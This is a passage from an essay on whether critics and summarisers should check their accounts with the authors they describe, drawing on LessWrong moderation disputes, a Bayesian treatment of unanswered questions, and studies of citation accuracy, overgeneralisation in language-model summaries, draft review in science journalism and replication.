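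A model could run the same check in the other direction, comparing the review with the book as easily as it compares Bensinger's post with the review. Bensinger complained that people were eager to correct his account of MacAskill but showed little interest in MacAskill "strawmanning MIRI a dozen different ways". If only one side's summary is checked, readers may conclude that the other side's was accurate.

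In his reply, MacAskill agreed with the models on the main points. That is encouraging, but it is one case, and Shlegeris reported it because it supported him. Bensinger had thanked Max Harms and several other MIRI staff for feedback and phrasing, but the misreading remained. They may have missed it because they mostly shared his side of the argument. But at least one of them, Harms, broadly liked MacAskill's review and thanked him for it in *Max Harms's Shortform*, although he disagreed with its conclusion. A model might have caught the claim about monitoring before publication, and a one-line message to MacAskill would have settled it.

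### What stays on the page after a reply

On LessWrong, *A reply to MacAskill on If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* now opens with two notices. In the first, Bensinger writes that Habryka has suggested he misunderstood MacAskill, apologises if he did, and promises to link to any clarification. The second is "Will replies below." The EA Forum copy has only the first notice, although MacAskill's reply is also in the comments there. Bensinger left the disputed passages unchanged, so the post still contains the claim that MacAskill is more or less calling on governments to sit back.

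The notices are better than nothing, but "Will replies below" doesn't show that MacAskill rejected most of the account, or which parts he rejected. To find out, a reader has to get through a very long post and then find the right comment.

Bensinger had a good reason to keep the disputed sentences, because many of the comments quote them and would make little sense without them. But he could have added a line after each one saying that MacAskill doesn't believe it. A critic can also withdraw a claim in the text itself, as titotal did with his accusation of falsehood against the *AI 2027* forecasters.

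A smaller correction in the same discussion went better. The book's online supplement had compared a specialised AI chip with the processors in ordinary computers, and a commenter objected that graphics chips would be a fairer comparison. Someone who had helped write that section replied, partly defending the comparison, and said the supplement now had a footnote making clear where the claim came from. Later readers of the supplement can see the footnote even if they never read the discussion.

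The people who most needed MacAskill's clarification may never have seen it. Bensinger had hoped that MacAskill would correct any false impression loudly, because so many people had seen the review on X. MacAskill posted his detailed answer in the comments of two forums, where people who had seen only the review would have had little reason to look. Nobody has published figures on how many people read it.

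## Does an author owe critics a reply?

MacAskill apologised for replying late to Bensinger, who had misunderstood several of his main views. Readers who took his silence as confirmation of Bensinger's account would have been wrong. Readers still draw conclusions from unanswered comments, and people on LessWrong have argued for years about whether they should. In 2025 that argument contributed to a three-year ban for Said Achmiz, who had clashed with Sabien two years earlier.

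### Achmiz's question about "authenticity"

Around New Year 2020, a user called Vaniver published a post about Circling, a group exercise in which people talk about what they notice in themselves and each other during the conversation. Achmiz asked what he meant by "authentic" and "authenticity". Vaniver didn't mind the question. He had already edited the post after reading a more specific comment, that the post relied too heavily on that one word.

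The question nevertheless led to a long argument between Achmiz and Oliver Habryka, who heads the LessWrong team. In *Banning Said Achmiz (and broader thoughts on moderation)*, Habryka (2025) counted about 40 comments of his own in a thread of roughly 35,000 words.

Habryka told Achmiz that around a dozen authors had described the same experience to him. They thought Achmiz was asking a question out of curiosity and tried to help, then realised many comments later that he wanted them to defend their reasoning. Achmiz replied that asking for a definition is a criticism only if the author can't supply one. Habryka said that in practice this obliges every author to answer or look ignorant.

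Achmiz thought that authors do owe critics a reply. He wrote that if an author ignores a simple request for a definition or an example, readers should assume the author is ignorant. He added that people who don't want to engage with commenters shouldn't post on a discussion forum. He considered this duty equal to the duties to give evidence and to correct factual errors, because he thought forums that accept it get closer to the truth.

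He soon added that the author doesn't have to reply under the comment. She can answer in a later post or link to something she has already written. Somebody else can also link to her earlier answer, or write a new one that she endorses.

Habryka didn't think this helped much, since the options that fall to the author take about as much work as a reply. He said the supposed duty to answer every objection was the most common complaint in the site's user interviews, and the main reason Yudkowsky had stopped taking part. Achmiz thought Yudkowsky's writing had become much worse since he left. Habryka disagreed and pointed to a book Yudkowsky had written without any online discussion, though one writer's career is poor evidence for either view.

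Another user in the thread had sometimes ignored comments without noticing any bad consequences, and was puzzled that other authors felt so obliged to reply. The voting system may partly explain why they do. Someone pointed out that one or two strong upvotes can make a critical comment look as if many readers agree with it. Habryka thought that most people who upvoted Achmiz's questions still liked the post and only wanted a little more explanation, but an author can't tell from the score whether readers are curious or have begun to doubt her.

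### What the moderators decided in 2023 and 2025

When the moderators dealt with the Sabien–Achmiz conflict in 2023, Raemon limited Achmiz to three comments per post per week, enough to ask a question and follow it up but not to keep an author answering for days. Raemon was willing to lift the limit if Achmiz found a way to stop implying that people had to engage with him.

Raemon didn't object to requests for examples, and was fairly happy with a weaker version of Achmiz's rule, under which an unanswered request makes the post less trustworthy. But an author might not answer because she expects the conversation to go nowhere, has too many such comments, or wants an advanced discussion without stopping for beginners' objections.

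Achmiz denied ever claiming that the site had such a rule. He wrote that people should feel comfortable downvoting and ignoring any comment they thought unproductive, including his. He also asked how an ordinary user could enforce a norm when a moderator could contradict that user in one sentence. Another user answered that people strengthen a norm whenever they reward those who follow it or punish those who don't, and that moderators can find a well-established norm very hard to change. This seems right, because an author who has seen readers penalize somebody for not answering will expect the same treatment, even if a moderator has said otherwise in a thread she hasn't read.

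The limit lasted about three months, and Raemon didn't plan to renew it unless a problem came up. In 2025, after further disputes, Habryka banned Achmiz from the site for three years. He gave several reasons, including what he saw as veiled contempt for authors and attacks on people who used their moderation tools. In his explanation, he said that ignoring Achmiz was "not usually a socially viable option" for authors.

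Habryka argued that a critic has an easier job than an author. The critic can ask a short question, collect upvotes because readers rarely downvote questions, and leave the discussion at any time without anyone minding. The author feels responsible for answering. Habryka guessed that a reply most readers will accept takes about five times as long to write as the criticism. At that rate, if ten readers each spent five minutes on a question, the author would need more than four hours to answer them all.

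In *Comment on “Banning Said Achmiz”*, Zack M. Davis (2026) defended his friend Achmiz. Davis thought the difference in effort was irrelevant. He argued that an author who cares about the truth should be glad of good questions, because other people are checking her work for free. He added that readers can downvote bad questions, and that they tend to give a thorough answer more karma than the question that prompted it, so the author is rewarded for replying.

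This is a good argument for welcoming questions, but the author still loses her four hours. It also relies on readers to downvote questions that aren't worth answering. If they upvote any question they'd quite like answered, she can't use the votes to decide which ones she can safely skip.

Davis also complained that Habryka had misrepresented Achmiz by quoting his strict statement from 2020 but not the later explanation that an author could meet the duty in other ways. Habryka's post does link to the explanation, but only in a footnote. Davis reads Achmiz's statements as consistent, because Achmiz thinks bad comments deserve no answer but regards simple requests for definitions and examples as productive. This reading makes the duty much narrower, but it doesn't settle who decides whether a request is simple. The author and the questioner will probably disagree about that in a long thread.

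Davis then checked some of the complaints. In June 2025 Habryka had listed authors whom he believed Achmiz had discouraged from posting, including the bloggers Scott Alexander and Jacob Falkovich. Alexander told Davis that he had no direct opinion of Achmiz and couldn't remember any personal experience with him. Falkovich had written in 2018 that his view of Achmiz turned from negative to positive once he learned that Achmiz was disagreeable on purpose. Habryka replied that Achmiz's name had come up in a conversation with Alexander in about 2019, and Alexander said he trusted Habryka's memory of this.

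So Habryka's list was less reliable than it looked. But Davis also found several authors who had complained in public, including Sabien, who had kept a post off LessWrong because of Achmiz. The complaints Davis quotes are mostly about how unpleasant Achmiz's comments were, so they don't show how many authors stay away because they feel they have to reply. The main evidence for that is still Habryka's account of what users told him.

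### Would a written policy free authors from replying?

In 2023, Achmiz suggested that if the moderators were worried that authors wrongly believed they had to reply, they could tell everyone that replies were optional.

Habryka objected that a notice telling authors they didn't have to reply would have to replace something more important in the site's short guidelines, and that people soon stop seeing text that appears everywhere. He also compared it to a sign against screaming in a room where people scream, since authors would still feel pressure to reply and would trust the moderators less. Raemon was more hopeful about a message suggesting that someone might like to move on, shown only when they had downvoted and replied to the same person twice in one thread. Achmiz thought this could work.

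By the time of the ban, Habryka expected that even a separate post or a line in the guidelines for new users saying that nobody has to reply would change little. Moderators and authors had already said so in the 2020 thread, but most people had never read it. He thought each new question from Achmiz would still seem to need an answer, and there would always be enough voters who hadn't seen the pattern.

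One user answered that an official policy would be stronger than a clarification buried in a thread. If somebody wrote that an author must be ignorant because she hadn't replied, any bystander could link to the policy, and the moderators could act against the comment. Achmiz could still think an author ignorant, but he would find it harder to convince other readers. The user compared the idea to LessWrong's policy on AI-written text, which people can cite when they disagree about what the site allows.

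That is a reasonable case for having a policy, and a bystander can link to one with very little effort. But the link works best as a response to people who openly accuse the author. Many readers will notice an unanswered question and think a little less of the post without saying so, and nobody will know to send them the link.

In *Obligated to Respond*, published shortly after the ban, Sabien (2025) thought it naive to tell authors they can just ignore a comment, because people who give this common advice often overlook the social consequences of not answering. He agreed that the advice is literally true and that people often forget they can stop typing and walk away. One reader replied that he had felt these social pressures too, but that people who say there is no obligation don't usually seem blind to them and may only mean that an author is allowed to accept the consequences.

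### When is silence evidence of a weak case?

Under a policy that authors owe critics no reply, an author who stays silent has not behaved badly. Readers may still learn something from her silence, depending on how often she would have stayed silent regardless of whether the criticism was right.

Bayes' rule, which updates a probability on new evidence, shows how large the difference can be. Suppose a critic asks two authors for an example of the problem their posts describe, and neither answers. Before the critic asks, readers think there is a 20 percent chance, for each author, that the author has no good example. The numbers are invented.

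| | Author who usually replies | Author who rarely replies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of silence if she has a good example | 10% | 95% |
| Chance of silence if she has none | 70% | 98% |
| Chance that she has none, given her silence | 64% | 20.5% |

For the author who usually replies, the calculation is:

(0.2 × 0.7) / (0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.1) ≈ 0.64

For the author who rarely replies, it is:

(0.2 × 0.98) / (0.2 × 0.98 + 0.8 × 0.95) ≈ 0.205

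Readers should now think the first author probably has no example, but they have learned almost nothing about the second, who would almost always have ignored the question. Achmiz's rule that readers should take a silent author to be ignorant is therefore far too strong for someone like Yudkowsky, who, according to Habryka, has only ever answered a small fraction of the comments he receives.

The result is a little unfair to the first author, whose good habits make her look worse when she takes a week off. She can avoid this by telling readers she is away.

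Davis argued that a norm against treating silence as evidence would require readers to believe something false, because authors who can't answer really are more likely to stay silent. He is right that nobody can abolish this by decree. But the strength of the evidence depends on what authors do, and norms affect that. Suppose the first author stops feeling obliged to reply. She now ignores half of the questions she could answer well, and 80 percent of those she couldn't. Her silence then raises the chance that she has no example only from 20 to about 29 percent:

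(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.5) ≈ 0.29

Conversely, if nearly every author with a good answer gives it, readers have good reason to suspect the few who don't, and those few will feel more pressure to reply. This helps explain why Habryka could be right about the guidelines. A policy that authors don't read won't change how often they reply, so readers will interpret silence as they did before. A policy they followed would protect busy authors, but also authors who have no answer.

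Readers can often interpret an unanswered question better from the thread itself than from the author's general habits. One participant in the 2020 discussion took complete silence to mean only that the author was busy. He was much more suspicious when an author kept replying to someone without ever answering the original question. Lack of time doesn't explain that omission, since the author clearly had time to reply.

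The work a reply would take also matters. Achmiz had a point about definitions and examples, because an author who already has examples in mind can type one out in a minute. If she ignores a 5,000-word critique, she may only have decided that a reply would take too long.

Vaniver added that the audience matters. An author loses little by ignoring the one person who asks what "authenticity" means if everybody else knows. But if she is treating an obscure term as common knowledge, other confused readers learn from the question that they weren't alone, and she loses more by ignoring it.

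Another commenter in the thread disliked keeping score at all, and said that when an author doesn't answer "what about X?", readers should think about X for themselves. This is good advice when readers can judge the point. They can often tell whether an argument has a hole in it, and the author's silence then adds little. But they can't work out which real cases an author had in mind when she wrote that something "often happens".

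An author's silence is especially poor evidence that a critic has described her view correctly. Readers can check what she wrote, and if the dispute is about what she believes now, she may not have seen the critique. She has more reason to reply to a misdescription of her view than to an ordinary objection, because other people can answer the objection for her.

### A small duty for everyone

People on the EA Forum have had the same argument in a friendlier form. A staff member wrote a post telling authors they could leave comments unanswered, arguing that a norm of always replying wastes people's time and may stop them from posting at all. The staff member knew someone who had agreed to pay their partner a fine for replying to any comment on their own post within the first week.

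One commenter agreed that nobody should have to answer everything, but thought authors should usually try to answer substantive comments. He compared posting without replying to giving a talk and taking no questions, which is sometimes the right decision but still a loss. He thought that if everyone fully accepted silence, readers would assume an author who had no answer was just busy, and good questions would get less attention than they deserved. He would rather people posted half as much and engaged properly with the comments.

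Another user answered that MacAskill found posting on the forum very uncomfortable because of the comments, and that authors may have to choose between replying and writing something new. The commenter still ideally wanted everyone to feel a bit of obligation to reply and nobody to feel an overwhelming one. He thought the average sense of obligation on the forum was about right, but that some authors felt an overwhelming obligation while others felt none.

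A mild duty to reply is more sensible than either of the positions on LessWrong. With it, readers can still infer something from an author's silence, and they get some answers they would otherwise miss. But it is hard to create this duty by urging authors to reply, because the people who take a reminder to heart are mostly those who already feel obliged. A post urging more replies will worry anxious authors without changing the rest, and those who already ignore good questions may use advice to relax as an excuse.

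Replies that take less effort avoid part of this problem. The same commenter suggested that an author can write "good point", say that she wants to think about it, or admit that she has never found this kind of argument convincing and isn't sure why. Readers then know that she has seen the objection and roughly what she thinks of it.

### Yudkowsky's request for Pope's strongest objection

An author who faces a long critique can also answer one part of it. After Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on the podcast *Bankless* that AI was almost certain to end humanity, Quintin Pope (2023) went through the interview claim by claim in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Pope, who works on alignment and put the chance of doom at about 5 percent, had noticed that optimists rarely engaged with the pessimists' specific arguments. Yudkowsky replied to one part of the critique in 2023.

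Yudkowsky commented that the post was "kinda long" and asked Pope which part he thought was strongest, so that Yudkowsky could test whether it held up. He also wondered why Pope had chosen to criticize an unrehearsed podcast for a general audience rather than Yudkowsky's more careful writing.

Pope chose his answer to Yudkowsky's remark that AI systems don't get smarter as people run them. Pope had taken this to mean that models don't improve as developers train them, and was "pretty sure" it was wrong. Yudkowsky replied that Pope had completely misunderstood. He said he had meant that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, doesn't get smarter each time somebody uses it, whereas people keep learning throughout their lives.

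That short reply corrected an error in how Pope had described Yudkowsky's argument, one Pope hadn't suspected despite having read a great deal of Yudkowsky's work. Pope thanked him and added the correction to the post, directly below the relevant passage. He then explained why he thought the corrected argument was wrong too. He wrote that developers could let a model keep learning while people use it but usually choose not to, and that researchers who have built such systems haven't found that the systems need vastly less data.

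The exchange was less useful, though, as a test of the whole critique. Pope had also told Yudkowsky that he most wanted an answer to a much longer argument, that human evolution provides little evidence about how AI training will turn out. Yudkowsky replied only to the other objection. A misread claim often looks obviously false, so the objection a critic feels surest of may rest on a misreading. Asking for the strongest objection is therefore a good way to find misunderstandings, but the author can't assume that the rest of the critique is equally mistaken. She would learn more by asking which objection, if correct, would most damage her conclusion.

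The comment also annoyed people. One reader, who had donated to MIRI and mostly agreed with Yudkowsky about the danger, was so disappointed by the response that he slightly lowered his estimate of the chance of doom. Others thought that Yudkowsky owed Pope nothing, because he had already debated his views at length with Christiano, Ngo and Shah, and that answering one point was better than answering none. Yudkowsky's defenders were right about the evidence, since a busy man's reluctance to read a long post is little evidence about whether AI is dangerous. But several readers disliked the tone more than the offer, and Yudkowsky could have avoided some of the annoyance by leaving out the remark about length.

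Yudkowsky also complained that the critique addressed a podcast, and advised critics to pick an item from his written list of reasons to expect disaster. Pope had done so seven months earlier, in a post on the same evolution argument. In those seven months, the post had received less than 5 percent as many comments as the podcast critique got in a day. Authors who want critics to engage with their most careful work could start by replying to the critics who already do.

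### Declining to reply, or letting someone else do it

An author with no time to answer even one objection can say so, ideally in the post itself before anyone has commented, as MacAskill once did on the EA Forum. Readers then expect silence whether or not the author has a good answer, so they can't infer anything about the author's case from it. An announcement made only after a hard question arrives is a little suspicious.

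Vaniver wanted authors to be able to decline a question by saying that it concerns something the post takes for granted. Readers would think less of an author who did this with an obscure idea, but wouldn't mind if the idea was familiar. An author who has no examples yet can also say so and call her claim speculative. This takes one sentence, and readers learn more from it than from silence or a vague defence.

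Other people can often answer critics for an author. A reader who knows her work can link to the post where she dealt with the same objection, and any competent researcher can point out a mistake in a critic's reasoning. Third parties can only guess at what she meant, as Habryka did with MacAskill. But she can confirm a correct guess in a few seconds by replying "yes, that's what I meant", which meets even Achmiz's version of the duty to reply.

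## Is there evidence that involving authors makes accounts more accurate?

Ngo and MacAskill both corrected serious mistakes about their views, but the exchanges that become public are probably the unusual ones. We can't tell from them how often summaries and critiques are wrong, or how many of the mistakes an author would catch. Shah drew on more cases when he reported that authors mostly had nitpicks, but he didn't count them. There is more evidence from medicine, psychology and science journalism, though it concerns texts quite different from forum posts about AI.

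### How often do writers misreport the papers they cite?

Medical researchers have been checking each other's references since the 1980s. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared claims in medical texts with the sources cited for them. The studies covered 32,074 "quotations", meaning any claims with a reference attached, whether or not they repeat the source's words. About 16.9 percent of the quotations had errors, and 8.0 percent had major errors, where the source doesn't support the claim at all.

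One early study classed as a major error the statement that immediate memory is intact in Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder, because the cited sources never mentioned the condition. A typical minor error was "42 patients" where the source had described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. The total also includes cases where a writer cites a review for a finding that the review took from another paper. This credits the wrong people, but the writer may still have described the finding correctly.

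Writers don't seem to be getting better at this. *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015) estimated a higher error rate, 25.4 percent, but it used a different method. Some studies report only how many references they checked, and writers often cite the same reference for several claims. In 2025 Baethge and Jergas estimated the missing number of claims, which lowers the error rate. When they applied this method to the studies from their first review, the rate fell to 17.0 percent.

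If the same rate applied to a newsletter, and a typical summary made five claims about a paper, the share of summaries with at least one mistake would be:

1 − (1 − 0.169)^5 ≈ 0.60

For major errors alone, the share would be about 34 percent. Both figures assume that one mistake doesn't make another more likely. They are probably too high for a newsletter like Shah's, because he had just read the paper he was describing, while a medical writer with 40 references may have skimmed some of them years ago. The rate also varies a lot within medicine, where Baethge and Jergas calculated that a new study could plausibly find anything from 5 to 46 percent.

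The people who checked these references read the sources but didn't ask the original authors what they meant. In the seven studies that reported agreement between checkers, they agreed fairly well, averaging 0.73 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. So the medical figures show that there are plenty of mistakes to catch, but they include only mistakes that a second reader could catch without the author's help.

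### Do language models keep the limits of a finding?

Language models can now summarize almost any paper, and can produce thousands of summaries that no author will ever see. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) collected 4,900 summaries from 10 models for *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*. Most summarized abstracts from leading science and medical journals, and the rest summarized full medical articles.

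They counted a conclusion as broad if it did any of these things:

- described a whole category without saying how many or which members, as in "parental warmth is protective"
- put a result in the present tense, as if it held beyond the people studied
- recommended an action

One abstract reported that two specific weekly doses of dulaglutide, a diabetes drug, controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes. A Llama model called the drug "an effective and safe treatment option" for these patients, omitting the doses, the 26-week period and the comparison with a placebo.

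Of 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. The table gives the number of additional broad conclusions in 100 summaries by each of four models, depending on how Peters and Chin-Yee asked for the summaries.

| Model | Simple request | Asked to work step by step | Told not to introduce inaccuracies |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o | 45 | 55 | 60 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69 | 56 | 73 |
| DeepSeek | 26 | 48 | 67 |
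| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 11 | 19 | 4 |

Most models did worse when told to be accurate, though Claude 3.5 Sonnet was an exception. Across all the abstracts, the instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may have encouraged it, just as telling someone not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they didn't test this.

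Experts did much better than the models. Peters and Chin-Yee took 100 medical articles and compared summaries by some of the models with those specialists had written for NEJM Journal Watch, a digest for doctors. The models' summaries had almost five times the odds of containing a broad conclusion as the specialists' summaries, which didn't differ significantly from the articles. This suggests that a careful expert can usually keep the limits of a finding, which is good news for newsletters written by researchers.

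Their test is strict, though. They count "coffee does not increase" as broader than "coffee did not increase", and few researchers would object to that change of tense. Peters and Chin-Yee also didn't ask whether the evidence justified the broader version, and they didn't show the summaries to the papers' authors. Some authors might have been pleased with them. Of the 200 abstracts in the main sample, 108 already contained a broad conclusion, so many scientists are happy to generalise. An author check is weak protection against overstatement, because overstatement makes the author's work sound more important.

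An author's check may also fail when the author is honest. *Generics in science communication* (2026) reports how laypeople, scientists and two leading language models interpreted general statements of scientific conclusions. Laypeople interpreted them differently from scientists, so scientists who use them may lead readers to overgeneralise without realising it. An author might therefore approve "this training method prevents deception" because she takes it to mean "in the models we tested", while newsletter subscribers take it to mean all models. The language models rated scientific conclusions higher than either group of people did, and *Generics in science communication* suggests this may be why their summaries contain so many general statements.

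### Have newer models fixed the problem?

Developers have since replaced all ten models that Peters and Chin-Yee tested. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) examined seven newer systems that read many documents and write a report with citations. For each main conclusion in a report, one AI agent searched the cited documents for supporting evidence, and another searched them for evidence that limited or contradicted it. A language model then scored, from 1 to 5, how far the conclusion went beyond the evidence.

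Singha Roy and colleagues regard a conclusion that scores 3 or more as materially misleading. At least 22 percent of each system's conclusions scored that high on each of four sets of questions. The share was about a quarter for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, about half for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, and 85 to 93 percent for Google's Gemini Deep Research. One cause may be that the systems don't read enough. GPT-5.6 Luna, another OpenAI model, opened only 19 percent of the pages it cited.

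These scores came from a model judging conclusions drawn from many documents, so they can't be compared directly with error rates for summaries of single papers. They are more relevant to reviews of the whole alignment field. If a reviewer concludes from ten papers that overseers can usually detect deception, each paper's author can confirm that the review describes their own result correctly. But none of them is responsible for the overall conclusion, and several may not know the other papers well enough to dispute it.

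In *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old*, Zyskind (2026) tested a way to correct models' descriptions of individual papers. Zyskind took 40 research questions from papers newly accepted at a conference that had appeared after the models were trained, and asked six systems from OpenAI and Anthropic whether anyone had studied each question. The models could search for earlier work but couldn't see the paper that answered the question.

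The models often described an older paper as answering the question almost completely, and 34 of 43 such descriptions were wrong. But when Zyskind had the models check the cited papers separately, they rejected 31 of those 34. On a larger set of questions, made by altering ones that published papers had answered, three of the models rejected 120 of 138 wrong descriptions (87 percent) and 15 of 245 correct ones (6 percent).

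The difference was largest for GPT-6 Astra. When it had to answer yes or no, it judged 98 percent of the 40 questions to be unstudied, but only 8 percent of its ordinary answers stated this plainly. Zyskind then built each answer from the model's yes-or-no judgment and its separate checks of the papers, which raised the share of plain answers to 95 percent. Better models alone might not have achieved this, since in a comparison of 22 models, the more capable ones judged more accurately but tended to have a larger gap between their judgments and what they told the user.

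This is better evidence for a remedy than anything from the forums, and it didn't involve the papers' authors. They might even have been worse judges, since an author may like the idea that her old paper nearly answers a new question. The evidence also supports checking a summary claim by claim, though a model still has no access to what an author never wrote down.

### What happens when science writers show scientists their drafts?

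Science writers have been sending drafts to researchers for decades, and some are enthusiastic about the results. Philip Ball (2018) wrote that he did it whenever he could and thought it advisable, and that he could hardly remember a scientist being obstructive. The scientists pointed out errors, suggested better explanations and added nuance, and he had no doubt that this made his work more accurate. The American Physical Society asks writers for its Focus series to send each article to the paper's authors before publication.

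Stuart Borman (1998), in *Science Writer's Rule*, described the same practice at the magazine *Chemical & Engineering News*. He had some bad experiences with it too, but said that for each one he could tell 100 stories of reviewers improving his articles.

Ball and Borman had each checked drafts this way for years, so their experience is stronger evidence than one published email exchange. But both were defending a practice they had chosen, and neither compared articles that scientists had seen before publication with articles that scientists hadn't. Some of the improvements may also have come from having any knowledgeable reader, since Borman sent drafts to outside experts as well as to the researchers he was writing about.

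Counting the changes scientists ask for wouldn't show whether their involvement makes articles more accurate, either. Carsten and Illman (2002), in *Perceptions of accuracy in science writing*, noted that when researchers asked sources about errors in science news, many pointed to objective mistakes, but a sizable number of comments were about style or missing information. A scientist who wants another paragraph about her method may be right that it would improve the article, but she hasn't found a mistake. In a fair test, people would compare the draft and the revised version with the original paper without knowing which version was which.

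Journalists who refuse to show drafts to sources are mostly worried about their independence. Ananyo Bhattacharya, the chief online editor of *Nature*, opposed showing drafts. Three British scientists replied in a piece carried by Nieman Lab that inaccuracy damages public trust in science reporting far more than a lack of independence does. Many publications let individuals decide whether sources see the text. Columbia Journalism Review reported that 65 percent of outlets without dedicated fact-checkers give the people who check facts no written guidelines, so practice varies.

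Scientists may want less control than journalists fear. For Undark's *Scientists and Journalists Square Off Over Covering Science and ‘Getting it Right’* (2018), a reporter contacted researchers who had answered a Twitter poll on the subject. Those who agreed to talk accepted that journalists should have editorial control and said they wouldn't insist on seeing quotes in advance. But many others refused to be interviewed or would only answer by email because they didn't trust journalists, and they may have wanted stricter terms.

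An alignment researcher who summarises a colleague's post starts with more knowledge than most reporters do, so the colleague should find fewer basic mistakes when checking it. The help with nuance that Ball describes probably applies better to alignment summaries. Most of the changes that Yudkowsky and Ngo requested from Shah concerned nuance, even though Shah is an expert in their field.

### Do authors use the check to remove criticism?

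Borman gives two examples of this. In the first, he was writing about a chemistry professor's new technique when another chemist told him that the idea wasn't completely original. When the professor saw this comment in the draft, he repeatedly phoned Borman and his editors to get it removed. He said that he was a very important person in chemistry, that he would be angry with the magazine forever, and that his students would be devastated. He also said that the comment was factually wrong, though his reasons were sketchy.

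Borman couldn't reach the other chemist before the magazine went to press, so he cut the comment. He later called this probably the worst decision he had made as a journalist. The other chemist was very disappointed and still believed what he had said. The professor was starting a company to sell the technique, and he persuaded Borman to leave that out too. Readers therefore missed an accurate report of a colleague's doubts and information that would have helped them judge the professor's motives.

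In the second example, two groups had reached the same result at about the same time, and an outside scientist told Borman that one group's work was better in one respect. The leader of the other group read this in the draft, phoned the scientist and convinced him that the comment was unfair. The scientist withdrew the comment, so Borman removed it. This case is harder to judge because the scientist may have learned something that changed his mind, which would have made the article more accurate, or he may have wanted to avoid a quarrel with a colleague.

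In both cases, the professor got rid of somebody else's assessment of his work. That supports separating summary from opinion, as Shah does, but doing so is less useful for a critic who shares a draft, since nearly everything in a critique is assessment.

The writer and editors always have the final say, so Borman thought prior review wasn't to blame. Yet he had the final say over the chemist's comment and still gave in. A critic on LessWrong has no print deadline, so she could wait until she reached the person she was quoting. But she may hope to work for the lab she is criticising, or may depend on the same funders, and she has no editor to support her.

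Borman's 100 to 1 is a figure of speech, though hundreds of better articles would easily outweigh two bad cases in a long career. He also could only count the pressure he noticed. A writer who knows that the author will read his draft may leave out a sharp sentence before sending it, without either of them thinking of this as a change, and we can't tell from Borman's stories how often that happens.

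### Should people who repeat a study have to consult its authors?

Psychologists have argued about a stricter version of draft sharing. In 2014 Daniel Kahneman proposed that anyone who wants to replicate a study, or repeat it to see whether the result holds up, should have to consult the original authors first. He hoped that journals and reviewers would eventually enforce this. A failed replication can damage the original authors' reputations, and they may know details that the paper left out.

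Opponents answered that a published description of the methods should be enough, and that scientists who don't want others to test their results shouldn't publish them. They agreed that working with the original authors is often productive, but objected to making it a duty. Some pointed out that journal referees criticise papers all the time without contacting the authors.

The comparison with referees partly supports Kahneman. A referee doesn't need to contact the author, because the editor normally passes on the report and the author can answer it before publication. That is close to what Kaufman wanted critics to do. People who publish a replication or a critique have no editor to pass it on unless a journal arranges it.

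Journals don't always handle responses from original authors well. When *Social Psychology* published an issue of replications in 2014, Simone Schnall, whose work was among those repeated, wanted to respond in the same issue. The editors told her there was no room for responses from any of the original authors. After a public argument, the editor-in-chief agreed to print responses and rejoinders in a later issue. Most of the methodologists who examined Schnall's main objection thought she was wrong, but readers of the first issue had no chance to see the objection.

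Psychologists have also tested whether expert advice changes the outcome of replications. Ebersole, Mathur and colleagues (2020) chose 10 replications whose original authors had expressed concerns about the design before anyone collected data. Only one of the 10 had produced a statistically significant effect, and commenters partly blamed the replicators' failure to follow expert advice. In Many Labs 5, the researchers revised the designs, put them through formal peer review, and ran the old and new versions in several laboratories. The typical study had about 1,280 participants in total.

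The revisions made almost no difference. The table shows the median effect size, measured as a correlation, where 0 means no effect.

| Version | Median correlation |
|---|---|
| Original studies | 0.37 |
| New tests of the criticised designs | 0.04 |
| New tests of the revised designs | 0.05 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of variation it accounts for, so the original effect accounts for about 14 percent and the effect in the revised studies for about a quarter of one percent. Addressing the authors' concerns didn't reproduce the original results, though those concerns may have been sincere.

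This is only indirect evidence about author involvement. Ebersole and colleagues tested whether expert review changes the result of an experiment, not whether it makes a description of someone's work more accurate. Review may fail to change a result because the effect barely exists, which no improvement in the design can fix. The advice came through formal peer review, so the results don't isolate what the original authors contributed. The 10 studies also weren't typical, because the researchers picked ones where the original authors had already objected.

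The result is still a warning about a common reply to critics. Suppose a critic reports that a lab's method for detecting deception failed when she tried it, and the lab answers that she used the wrong settings. The lab may be right, and she would be wise to try again with its settings, but its objection alone shouldn't persuade readers that the method works. In the *AI 2027* case, the authors' first reply likewise defended a speed-up that turned out to come largely from a bug.

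### What if the author's help makes the published work look clearer than it is?

Some replicators choose to do without the original authors' advice. *The Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative* describes a plan to ask authors for details of their methods but give the laboratories repeating the experiments only the description in the published article. The organisers wanted to know how well other scientists could reproduce a finding from what its authors had published, and private help would have made the findings seem more reproducible than they were. They also expected replies to be erratic, since authors often don't answer such requests.

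A critique or summary can likewise make a confusing post look clear if the author has privately explained it to the writer. That can mislead someone deciding whether to recommend the post to students. It matters less to someone deciding whether to fund the research, who mostly needs the author's actual view.

Authors may also be a little less helpful when others need them more. In a project to replicate cancer research, the replicators rated how much clarification each of 193 experiments needed and how helpful the original authors were in providing feedback and materials. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* reports a correlation of −0.20 between the two ratings. The correlation was similar when calculated across the 53 papers that the experiments came from, but with so few papers, the true correlation could be zero. The authors may have been tired of answering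 questions, or people who write unclear methods sections may also be bad at answering email. Summarisers may likewise get less help from authors whose posts are hardest to understand.

### What do authors say about public evaluation?

The Unjournal commissions experts to evaluate research papers and publishes their evaluations, along with any response from the authors. Most of the authors it surveyed hadn't asked for an evaluation. The Unjournal had chosen their papers because the work might matter for global priorities, then told the authors an evaluation was coming. Researchers criticised on LessWrong are in a similar position, though their critics aren't usually on a formal panel.

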